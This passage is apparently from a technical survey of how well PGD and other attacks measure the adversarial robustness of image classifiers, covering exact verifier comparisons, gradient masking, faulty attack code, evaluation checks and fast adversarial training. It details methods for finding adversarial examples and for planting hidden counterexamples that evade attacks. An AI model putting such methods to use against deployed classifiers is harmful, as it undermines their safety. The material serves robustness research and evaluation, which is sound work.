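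If k units can switch within the ball, there can be 2^k cases, so the running time depends mostly on k. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 units each at L-infinity ε = 0.1. One had gone through certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. On average, 121 of its units could switch, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In the other, which they had trained against PGD, an average of 546 units could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds per image.

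### Exact error rates on small networks

For some networks, the solver gave a definite answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table compares its L-infinity results with those of PGD. An image is breakable if the model classifies it correctly but the ball around it contains an adversarial example. The last column shows the share of breakable images that PGD missed. Each certified network was trained at the ε shown.

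| Training | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD came within 0.3 points of the exact error on the certified network, well within the standard of one or two points. At ε = 0.4, it was off by almost 10 points.

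PGD failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Networks trained for a larger ε were also harder to attack at the same distance. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore be made to look robust to PGD by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the edge of the ε-ball.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) examines one case in which PGD missed an adversarial example. With 200 steps and 10 restarts at L-infinity ε = 0.1, PGD did not change the network's correct classification of an MNIST "eight". An exact solver found a perturbation in the same ball that made the network classify the image as a "two". In the plane through the two perturbations, the gradients over a large part of the ball lead towards PGD's perturbation and away from the solver's.

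### How much longer than necessary

Exact solvers can also measure how far a minimum-norm attack is from the shortest perturbation. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for the Carlini–Wagner attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, using an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units. For ten images and all nine wrong classes of each, they narrowed down the shortest distance by binary search with the Reluplex verifier.

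On average, the attack's perturbations were within 11.6% of the shortest in L-infinity norm, and within about 6.3% in L1 norm on an adversarially trained copy of the network. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks. But in many cases, the shortest perturbation was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's. After a small step towards the true optimum, gradient descent could find it, while random steps hardly helped. The failures also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the attack did badly when targeting most of the wrong classes, because the gradient initially led away from the best perturbation.

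The verifier also showed that adversarial training had worked. On the 35 cases it solved for both networks, training against PGD raised the average L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. No attack can find an adversarial example closer than the nearest one, so PGD had been good enough to train against.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, again in the L-infinity ball. (They also proved that the attack problem is NP-complete for L2.) Their networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They ran PGD, Carlini–Wagner, four other attacks and random noise on over 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. On average, it was 4.1% longer than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% longer on CIFAR-10. Attack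 settings that used much less compute gave almost the same results, 4.7% and 2.0%.

Finding perturbations that are a few percent too long usually has little effect on measured robust accuracy. If every perturbation is 4% too long, an evaluator with budget ε wrongly counts as robust only the images whose nearest adversarial example is between about 0.96ε and ε away. If these distances are spread evenly from 0 to 2ε across all images, that is about 2% of images. If every perturbation is 11.6% too long, it is about 5%.

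### Exact distances in the L2 ball

The best exact evidence for L2 comes from Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. Their method, GeoCert, uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into polytopes, flat-sided regions within which it is linear. It works outwards from the region containing the image:

1. Compute the distance from the image to each face of the region, and put the faces in a queue.
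2. Take the nearest face from the queue. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the exact answer.
3. Otherwise, open the region on the other side of that face, add its faces to the queue, and return to step 2.

For L2, each distance is found by solving a small quadratic program. The method is exact because it always takes the nearest face first, so when it reaches the decision boundary, it has already ruled out everything closer.

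Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images and two tiny networks that classify digits as 1 or 7. The average L2 distance to the decision boundary was 1.555 for a network with 70 hidden units and 1.607 for one with 40. A mixed-integer solver gave the same averages, which is a useful check on both programs. On a network with 60 hidden units in three layers, neither program finished within five minutes per image.

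They also compared GeoCert with the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST images. The exact perturbations were 31.6% shorter on average, so the attack's were about 46% longer than necessary. This is surprisingly bad for an attack designed for L2, and much worse than its L-infinity results in Carlini and colleagues' study. Poorly chosen attack settings or sharp bends in the decision boundaries of such small networks could explain the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence about L2 attacks in general, and the comparison did not include PGD.

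### Searching over hidden units instead of pixels

An attacker can use a verifier's case-splitting to look for adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which does this for the L-infinity ball. The attack fixes some ReLU units as on or off and computes a bound on how badly the network could do in that case. If the bound rules out misclassification, the attack discards the case and all its subcases. Otherwise it fixes more units, prioritizing the cases with the worst bounds.

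BaB-Attack also uses PGD's near misses. It starts from a perturbation that almost fools the model, keeps most of the units as they are, and frees the ones that differ between near misses. A solver then optimises over what is left. On one MNIST model, adding this step raised the number of new adversarial examples from 10 to 32. PGD had apparently come close to many of these, but following the gradient from its end points did not reach them.

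Zhang and colleagues reserved the attack for the hardest images. They first ran two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, both targeting several classes in turn, then AutoAttack, and then a verifier on the images for which these attacks had failed. The table counts images out of 10,000 and excludes those the model misclassifies without an attack.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Proved robust | Broken by standard attacks | Undecided | Then broken by BaB-Attack |
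|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MNIST | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| B | MNIST | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| C | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| D | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| E | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| F | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |
| G | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5,015 | 1,071 | 0 | not run |
| H | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2,243 | 463 | 1 | not run |

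These counts give upper and lower bounds on the attacks' error. Model A kept 82.18% accuracy under the standard attacks, but its true robust accuracy is between 81.71% and 81.98%, so the attacks overestimated it by 0.20 to 0.47 points. For model F the range is wider, 0.26 to 12.07 points, because the verifier could prove little.

Models G and H are certified networks from Tjeng and colleagues' study, where PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 1.6% and 1.0% of all test images. Zhang and colleagues' much heavier attacks missed none on G and at most one on H. So on these two networks, the earlier shortfall came from that particular PGD attack, not from a limit on what standard attacks can find. The good results in the table are therefore weak evidence about runs of 3 to 20 steps.

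A verifier's bounds can also guide a gradient attack. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) combines the two and repeats the 2017 experiment with 100,000 random starts. The combined attack reached losses that PGD had not and ranked first in Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST challenge, which uses the L-infinity ball. This counts against the conjecture that no gradient attack would find much better maxima than PGD, although the combined attack also uses information that gradients don't contain.

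### The gap between certified and attacked L2 accuracy

On CIFAR-10, L2 certificates usually come from networks designed so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes. If moving the input by a distance r changes the vector of class scores by at most r, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·r. An image whose correct class leads the next-highest class by 0.6 is therefore certified against every perturbation shorter than 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. Computing the certificate takes a single forward pass, so this method works for networks far too large for an exact solver.

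*LipNeXt* (2026) introduces a new network of this type and lists the results of earlier ones. With extra training images from a generative model, the best of the earlier networks certify 53.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 budget of 108/255, or about 0.42. Liu and colleagues found that the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard kept 82.32% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.5. The gap is 29 points and would be wider at equal budgets.

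It would be a mistake to read this as the amount by which attacks might be wrong. For a single network, the gap has two parts:

attacked accuracy − certified accuracy = (attacked − true) + (true − certified).

Only the first part measures the weakness of the attack, since the second measures how loose the certificate is. The two figures also come from different networks, and limiting how fast a network's output can change makes it less accurate even without an attack.

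In the L-infinity results on MNIST, PGD found an error of 4.11% on the certified network at ε = 0.1, the exact error was 4.38%, and the best earlier certificate guaranteed at most 5.82%. PGD's underestimate therefore accounts for about 16% of the gap between the attack and the certificate, and the certificate's overestimate accounts for the other 84%. At ε = 0.4, the three figures were 39.22%, 48.98% and 62.49%, and PGD's share of the gap was 42%.

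For L2 on CIFAR-10, the attack probably accounts for only a small share of the gap, since very different attacks agree closely on the leading models. But certificates were supposed to make it unnecessary to infer this from agreement among attacks. Attacking the certifiable networks themselves at the same budgets would be more informative, because it would at least remove the difference between networks.

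### Counterexamples planted on purpose

Verifiers have bugs too, and a false certificate is hard to catch if no attack can find the adversarial example. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training small networks with hidden adversarial examples planted in them. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation in which every coordinate's magnitude was at least 98% of the L-infinity limit. They trained the network to misclassify the perturbed input by a very small margin, while training it against PGD with up to 150 steps and 150 restarts to make it resist all other perturbations. They then attacked the network with AutoAttack and with 5,000-step PGD from 1,000 random starts, and kept a planted example only if neither attack found any adversarial example in the same ball.

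Across 26 networks, 206 of 260 planted examples survived. The adversarial regions are tiny. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted examples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube extending that far in each direction fills about one part in 10^82 of the ball. The inputs had only 10 to 75 dimensions, so the large input space of a realistic network does not explain why PGD failed.

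This proves that PGD can miss an adversarial example however carefully one runs it. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, since Zhou and colleagues deliberately trained for it. However, ordinary adversarial training has a similar but milder effect. It removes the adversarial examples that PGD finds and leaves the others, so testing the finished model with PGD alone is likely to overestimate its robustness.

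The planted examples exposed faulty verifiers, which shows that certified figures can be wrong. On some networks with average pooling, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, wrongly certified all the planted cases as robust. Both used a library that treated two settings of the pooling layer as always equal, an error its developers have since fixed. A 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, gave false results on other types of network.

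The benchmark has since joined the field's annual competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that year's version has a counterexample, so any claim of robustness probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a residual network, a design closer to those used in practice.

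### From small networks to large ones

The percentages above probably don't carry over to large networks. Solvers finish on the easier cases, which may also be easier for attacks. Marro and Lombardi left out 12% of their MNIST examples and 16% of their CIFAR-10 examples because the solver hadn't reached a proven optimum. Carlini and colleagues' verifier finished only 38 of 90 L-infinity cases on the undefended network. Certified training makes networks easier to solve by reducing the number of units that can switch on or off, which also makes the networks unusually close to linear.

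It isn't clear whether PGD does better or worse as networks and inputs get larger. The theorems about random networks suggest that wider networks are closer to linear, which would help. But in more dimensions, a random start is less likely to land near a rare maximum, and in AutoAttack's L2 comparisons, PGD fell further short on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The reasons PGD fails are more likely to carry over. It misses adversarial examples when they are close to the edge of the ball or when most gradients lead to a worse maximum. Neither condition depends on the network being small or on using the L-infinity norm, although the curved surface of the L2 ball helps PGD when the loss is smooth.

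Running a mixed-integer solver alongside 10-step L2 PGD on small certified networks would directly measure the error of a short L2 attack. This missing experiment already looks feasible, because mixed-integer solvers accept the L2 norm, and one took about 4 to 6 seconds per image on the two tiny networks in Jordan and colleagues' tests.

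## Cases where L2-bounded PGD fails badly

L2-bounded PGD can miss most of the adversarial examples in the ball, even after thousands of steps. The clearest case is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks with ε = 0.3. They also attacked it with L2-bounded PGD and found "quite good accuracy" even at ε = 4.5, where the perturbations were large enough to confuse a person. Later attacks fooled this network and close copies of it on most images, using perturbations with an L2 norm less than half that.

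### Much shorter perturbations on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the L-infinity-trained network that Mądry's group had released. Their most successful L2 method was the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Its perturbations had a median length of 1.4, compared with 4.8 for L2 PGD. On an undefended network, the shortest perturbation that any of their attacks found for each image had a median length of 1.1, so the L-infinity training had added little L2 robustness.

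Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design and ran L2 PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts on each of 1,000 test images. The table shows their results alongside those of Schott's group and those of Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*. All three networks had L-infinity training, but they are not identical, so the rows are not directly comparable.

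| Study | L2 budget | Accuracy under L2 PGD | Other attack | Accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | 1.5 | 88% | Boundary Attack | 37% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 2 | 78.1% | Boundary Attack | 14.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 92.8% | Gradients averaged over noise | 0.0% |

In Tramèr and Boneh's test, PGD alone broke 21% of the images and all the L2 attacks together broke 88%, so PGD missed about three-quarters of the images that at least one attack broke. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows gradients, did no better.

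PGD is usually stronger than the Boundary Attack. On a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L2 attacks, accuracy was 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found the same reversal in its L-infinity network, the only one of its standard models that resisted gradient attacks but did poorly against attacks that use only the predicted label.

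### Why the gradients are useless

Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the network's first layer. Nearly all its filters have very small weights, but three each have a single large weight and act as thresholds. For a pixel value x, they compute a multiple of max(x − 0.3, 0) or max(x − 0.7, 0).

Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above 0.3 or lower a white one below 0.7, so these filters never switch on or off. The remaining loss is flat but smooth, and L-infinity PGD can increase it. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can easily cross the thresholds, for example by raising 11 black pixels to 0.6. But the filters' output is constant below 0.3, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise.

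A two-pixel example shows how much this can cost. Suppose both pixels start at 0, ε = 1, and the perturbation adds

0.1δ₁ + 5 · max(δ₂ − 0.3, 0)

to the loss. At the centre the gradient is (0.1, 0), so PGD moves to (1, 0), adds 0.1 to the loss and stays there. Raising the second pixel to 1 instead would add 3.5.

Restarts hardly help. If the attacker draws a start uniformly from an L2 ball of radius 2 in MNIST's 784 dimensions, a typical pixel changes by about 0.07, and only about one start in a hundred raises any pixel past 0.3. Even with a budget of 4.5, PGD changes each pixel by only 0.16 if it spreads the perturbation evenly.

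Other experiments support this explanation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding each pixel to black or white made an ordinary MNIST network about as robust to L-infinity attacks as Mądry's network. Schott and colleagues also tested a network with rounded inputs. Under L2 attacks with ε = 1.5, its accuracy was 3%, compared with 8% for the undefended network.

Li and colleagues argue instead that the failure occurs because adversarial training makes the loss flat around each image, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the attacker should use second derivatives. Their "second-order" attack adds random noise to the image many times, averages the ordinary gradients at the noisy points, and takes a normalised step along the average. In L2 with ε = 4, it reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 0.0% on the network trained by Mądry's method. On one trained with TRADES, a variant of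 adversarial training, it reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 3.2%.

Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because L-infinity PGD works well on the same kind of network. Their own account also fits the success of Li's attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, would raise about a sixth of the black pixels past the threshold, where the filters are active and their gradients are informative. Second derivatives are also an awkward explanation for a ReLU network, because its scores are linear between the points where units turn on or off.

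Part of the gap in Li's experiment may come from a weak baseline. The paper's formula for PGD adds the raw gradient, while its formula for the new attack normalises it. If the experiments followed those formulas, PGD took tiny steps wherever the gradient was small. That would help explain why Li's PGD left accuracy at 92.8% with a budget of 4, while Tramèr and Boneh's version left it at 78.1% with a budget of 2. Tramèr and Boneh normalised the gradient, so their result doesn't have this problem.

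Li's attack uses only gradients, so for L2 attacks on this network it disproves Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD.

### Masking that survives L2 training

This problem is usually called gradient masking: adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients are useless to an attacker. Training against L2 PGD doesn't always prevent it. Tramèr and Boneh trained two MNIST networks against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, using 100 PGD steps for L2, and both still learned the threshold filters. One network kept 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 56.0% under all L2 attacks combined.

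A network trained only against L2 attacks did much better, with 74.7% accuracy under PGD and 71.8% under all L2 attacks. The L-infinity network scored higher under L2 PGD than the L2-trained network did, so threshold filters would have achieved a lower L2 training loss. It was partly luck that training settled on a far more robust solution instead.

The problem seems to be much smaller on colour photographs. Li and colleagues did not see it on CIFAR-10, and they attribute its absence to the difficulty of flattening the loss in so many dimensions. The difference also follows from Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, because a threshold protects little when most pixels are neither black nor white. On their L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, gradient attacks in the L1 norm were far stronger than an attack without gradients.

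### Gradients that round to zero

Very large logits can also mask gradients, because the gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before attacking it with 100 steps of L-infinity PGD on cross-entropy. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. The same attack worked much better on the rescaled logits.

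On the full test set, the same network kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 1.6 points less than with no attack. It kept 40.22% under the complete AutoAttack ensemble.

If the correct class's logit leads by 200, for example, the next class has a probability of about e^(−200), which rounds to zero in single precision. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the lead to 20 and raises that probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision can represent.

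L2 attacks can fail earlier than L-infinity attacks as gradients shrink. An L-infinity sign step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but an L2 step divides the gradient by its length, and computing the length requires squaring the entries. Single precision can store 10⁻²⁵ but not its square, so if every entry is about that small, a straightforward calculation gives a length of zero. Programmers often add a small constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to the length to avoid dividing by zero, but this shrinks the step to almost nothing when the gradient is much shorter than the constant.

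### Faults in the attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues reran flawed evaluations of seven defences and then repaired the attacks. All results below are for L-infinity attacks on 100 test images.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients of zero | 95% | 1% |
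| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | Steps along tiny raw gradients | 77% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps along tiny raw gradients | 75% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Random transformations | Gradients from single random draws | 32% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy loss | 67% | 9% |

A few steps were not enough for L-infinity attacks on the ensemble defence, which kept 48% accuracy after 10 steps and none after 100. The closest L2 parallel is Huang and colleagues' result for undefended encoders such as ViT-B/16.

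An attack that follows the raw gradient has a similar problem, because its steps may be too short to reach the ball's surface. If the gradient has length 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, 100 steps cover at most 0.01, or 2% of the radius when ε = 0.5. Normalising the gradient fixes this.

Croce and Hein found that a huge step of 2ε worked better than any other on some L-infinity defences. They suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that PGD with such a step works as an informed random search. For L-infinity attacks, it is therefore a warning sign if a step of 2ε works best. This is a much weaker sign for L2 attacks, where a step of 2ε also works well on models with useful gradients.

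Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, so the original evaluators attacked the network without it and hoped the perturbations would still work. Pintor and colleagues broke the defence by keeping the compression when computing the prediction and treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time, so a step that suits one random draw may not suit the next. Attackers deal with this by averaging gradients over several draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and reduced the robust accuracy of one randomised CIFAR-10 defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. At that rate, a 10-step attack needs 200 gradients, so the number of steps is a poor guide to computation.

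The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss jump constantly. To attack it, Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, much as Li and colleagues did on MNIST. Croce and Hein reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, mostly with Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack. FAB found no adversarial examples for it.

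Software can also discard a successful attack. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last perturbation even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. This happened on 33% of the images for the random-transformation defence and 23% for k-winners-take-all. An attack can avoid this by checking for an error at every step. Saving the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is only a partial fix, because cross-entropy is a surrogate for error.

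None of these faults depends on the shape of the ball, so they can all affect L2 attacks too.

### How large the errors were in published work

Croce and Hein's tests show how common such failures were. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defences, 43 trained for L-infinity and six for L2. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight, all of them trained for L-infinity.

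In one case, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left accuracy at 69.62% after 100 steps. Targeting several wrong classes with the DLR loss reduced it to 29.73%, so the original evaluation probably failed mainly because of its loss, not its number of steps.

The L2 models held up much better. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 0.09 to 3.92 points below the reported figures on the five CIFAR-10 models and 6.79 points below on the ImageNet model. The difference from the L-infinity models probably has more to do with the type of defence than with the norm, so it doesn't show that L2 evaluations are safe. The six L2 models had mostly gone through fairly standard adversarial training, while many of the broken L-infinity defences used unusual losses or architectures. The drops were also modest for L-infinity models with standard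 adversarial training, such as 3.00 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model.

### Checks that reveal a failed attack

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and several other researchers published guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. According to Pintor and colleagues, at least 13 later defences still had badly flawed evaluations, partly because the guidelines are hard to apply. They therefore propose six automatic checks, each of which signals a problem if its condition holds:

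- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or its computation fails.
- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image.
- **Silent success:** the final perturbation fails, but an earlier one fooled the model.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
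- **Transfer failure:** the perturbation fools the substitute model used to compute gradients, but not the real one.
- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

A 10-step attack that makes any progress can't pass the fourth check as defined, because its last 10 steps are the whole attack. An evaluator has to run more steps to find out whether 10 were enough.

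The last check may be too sensitive. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class, so an adversarial example certainly exists. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six published robust models, and it failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable. But a search that gets stuck far from the image may still work well inside a small ball. Five of the six models had measured accuracy between 47% and 65%, which is typical of good L-infinity defences. The sixth kept 90% accuracy and failed the check on all ten images, which is much more suspicious.

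The MNIST network would probably pass all of these checks under L2 PGD. Its gradients are small but not zero, and its loss barely changes within a distance of 0.001. PGD levels off because the loss surface is nearly flat. The unconstrained attack should succeed too, since *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that L2 PGD breaks Mądry's network above ε = 6. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing their checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

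An evaluator also needs to run an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it beats PGD within the same budget, PGD has failed. RobustBench flags an evaluation when Square Attack gives a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack didn't beat the gradient attacks on the L2 models. Accuracy on the Engstrom CIFAR-10 model, for example, was 80.92% under Square Attack and 69.24% under the targeted gradient attack.

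But not every gradient-free attack would have revealed the MNIST failure. In Schott and colleagues' tests at ε = 1.5, the network kept 96% accuracy under random noise and 94% under perturbations transferred from another model. It kept 88% under PGD with gradients estimated numerically from the model's outputs, the same as under ordinary PGD, because the true gradients were useless and estimating them accurately didn't help. Only the Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, did much better than PGD.

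Running a gradient attack for longer can also help. In an example from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), the Carlini–Wagner attack made Mądry's MNIST network classify an image of a 0 as a 5. The perturbation had length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. A short run is therefore weak evidence of how small a perturbation can fool a model.

Adding a Boundary Attack can take little compute, because a gap as large as the one Tramèr and Boneh found would be obvious on 50 images.

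## Training against weaker attacks in the same ball

A stronger training attack makes a model more robust mainly where the weaker attack solves the inner maximisation badly. If one gradient step already comes close to the worst perturbation in the ball, nine more steps add computation but little robustness. Otherwise, the network can learn to resist that single step while remaining defenceless against PGD. Most of the evidence concerns L-infinity training, where this failure is common at the usual budgets. It should be much rarer in L2 training at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, mainly because that ball is smaller.

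### Danskin's theorem and its assumptions

Write φ(θ) for the inner maximum, the largest loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause when the weights are θ. Mądry and colleagues state Danskin's theorem for a compact set of perturbations and a loss whose gradient with respect to θ is continuous in both θ and δ. Under those conditions, φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in D of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y),

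where D is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If D contains only one perturbation δ*, then φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

One reason to train at the true maximiser is that the gradient there is the gradient of the worst-case loss. A step computed at any other perturbation lowers the loss there but may not lower the worst-case loss. For L2 attacks, the contraction condition guarantees a single maximiser δ*, and a slightly inaccurate attack then does limited harm. If the weight gradient changes by at most C‖δ − δ′‖₂ between two perturbations, an attack that ends within a distance r of δ* gives a weight gradient within Cr of the correct one.

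Trained networks don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land on one. PGD may also find a local maximum rather than the global one. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss in that region, but the worst loss elsewhere in the ball may rise.

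Ties between maximisers cause a further problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. To see how this can fail, suppose two perturbations, a and b, tie for the maximum, and the weight gradient is (1, 2) at a and (1, −2) at b. A step of −η(1, 2) lowers the loss at a by 5η but raises the loss at b, and therefore the worst-case loss, by 3η, however small the learning rate η is. A step of −η(1, 0) would lower both losses by η.

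Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that looks for a direction that works for all the maximisers. There can be infinitely many maximisers, so the method approximates the best direction from a finite sample, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD. But PGD training still gave better results on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

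Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties can cause the same problem. If the loss at b starts a small amount c below the loss at a, the step above still raises the worst-case loss whenever 3η is larger than c. Near-ties may well be common in the L-infinity ball, because PGD runs there end at separate local maxima with similar loss.

Adversarial training may never converge, even if the inner problem is solved perfectly. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a game in which attacker and classifier take turns making their best response. The result holds even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) reports that adversarial training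 against some kinds of visible perturbation can lower robust accuracy when training examples are scarce.

### One-step training and its collapse

The training attack that needs the least compute for the L-infinity ball is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one sign step of length ε from the unperturbed image. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks against it at ε = 8/255, and two more against 7-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

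| Network | Training attack | No attack | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | 7-step PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | 7-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate under FGSM than with no attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that a network can overfit to them. Their transfer tests support this. The FGSM-trained wide network's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 53.7% when they computed the FGSM perturbations on an undefended wide network instead of on the attacked network itself. Training had therefore made the network's own gradients useless to a one-step attacker without making the network robust.

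They found that at smaller budgets, FGSM often produced nearly the same perturbations as PGD and was a reasonable attack to train against. So whether training against FGSM fails depends on the size of the ball.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the failure during training, again in the L-infinity ball at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting. Before it happened, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so a single step was near-optimal in loss almost until the collapse.

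They attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. FGSM gives the exact worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. They measured how far this holds by averaging, over images, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the gradients had become almost perpendicular.

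The same collapse happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, trained at ε = 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise, so moving slightly within the ball switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, however, the collapse could not be traced to particular filters.

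How the loss changes along the attack direction also helps explain the high FGSM accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked an FGSM-trained network with steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was 38% after a step of 3/255, but 91% after a step of 5/255 in the same direction. PGD with a budget of 3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.2%. The network had learned to classify correctly at the larger distances but still made errors closer to the image, so a one-step attack would do more damage with a shorter step.

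### Random starts and shorter steps

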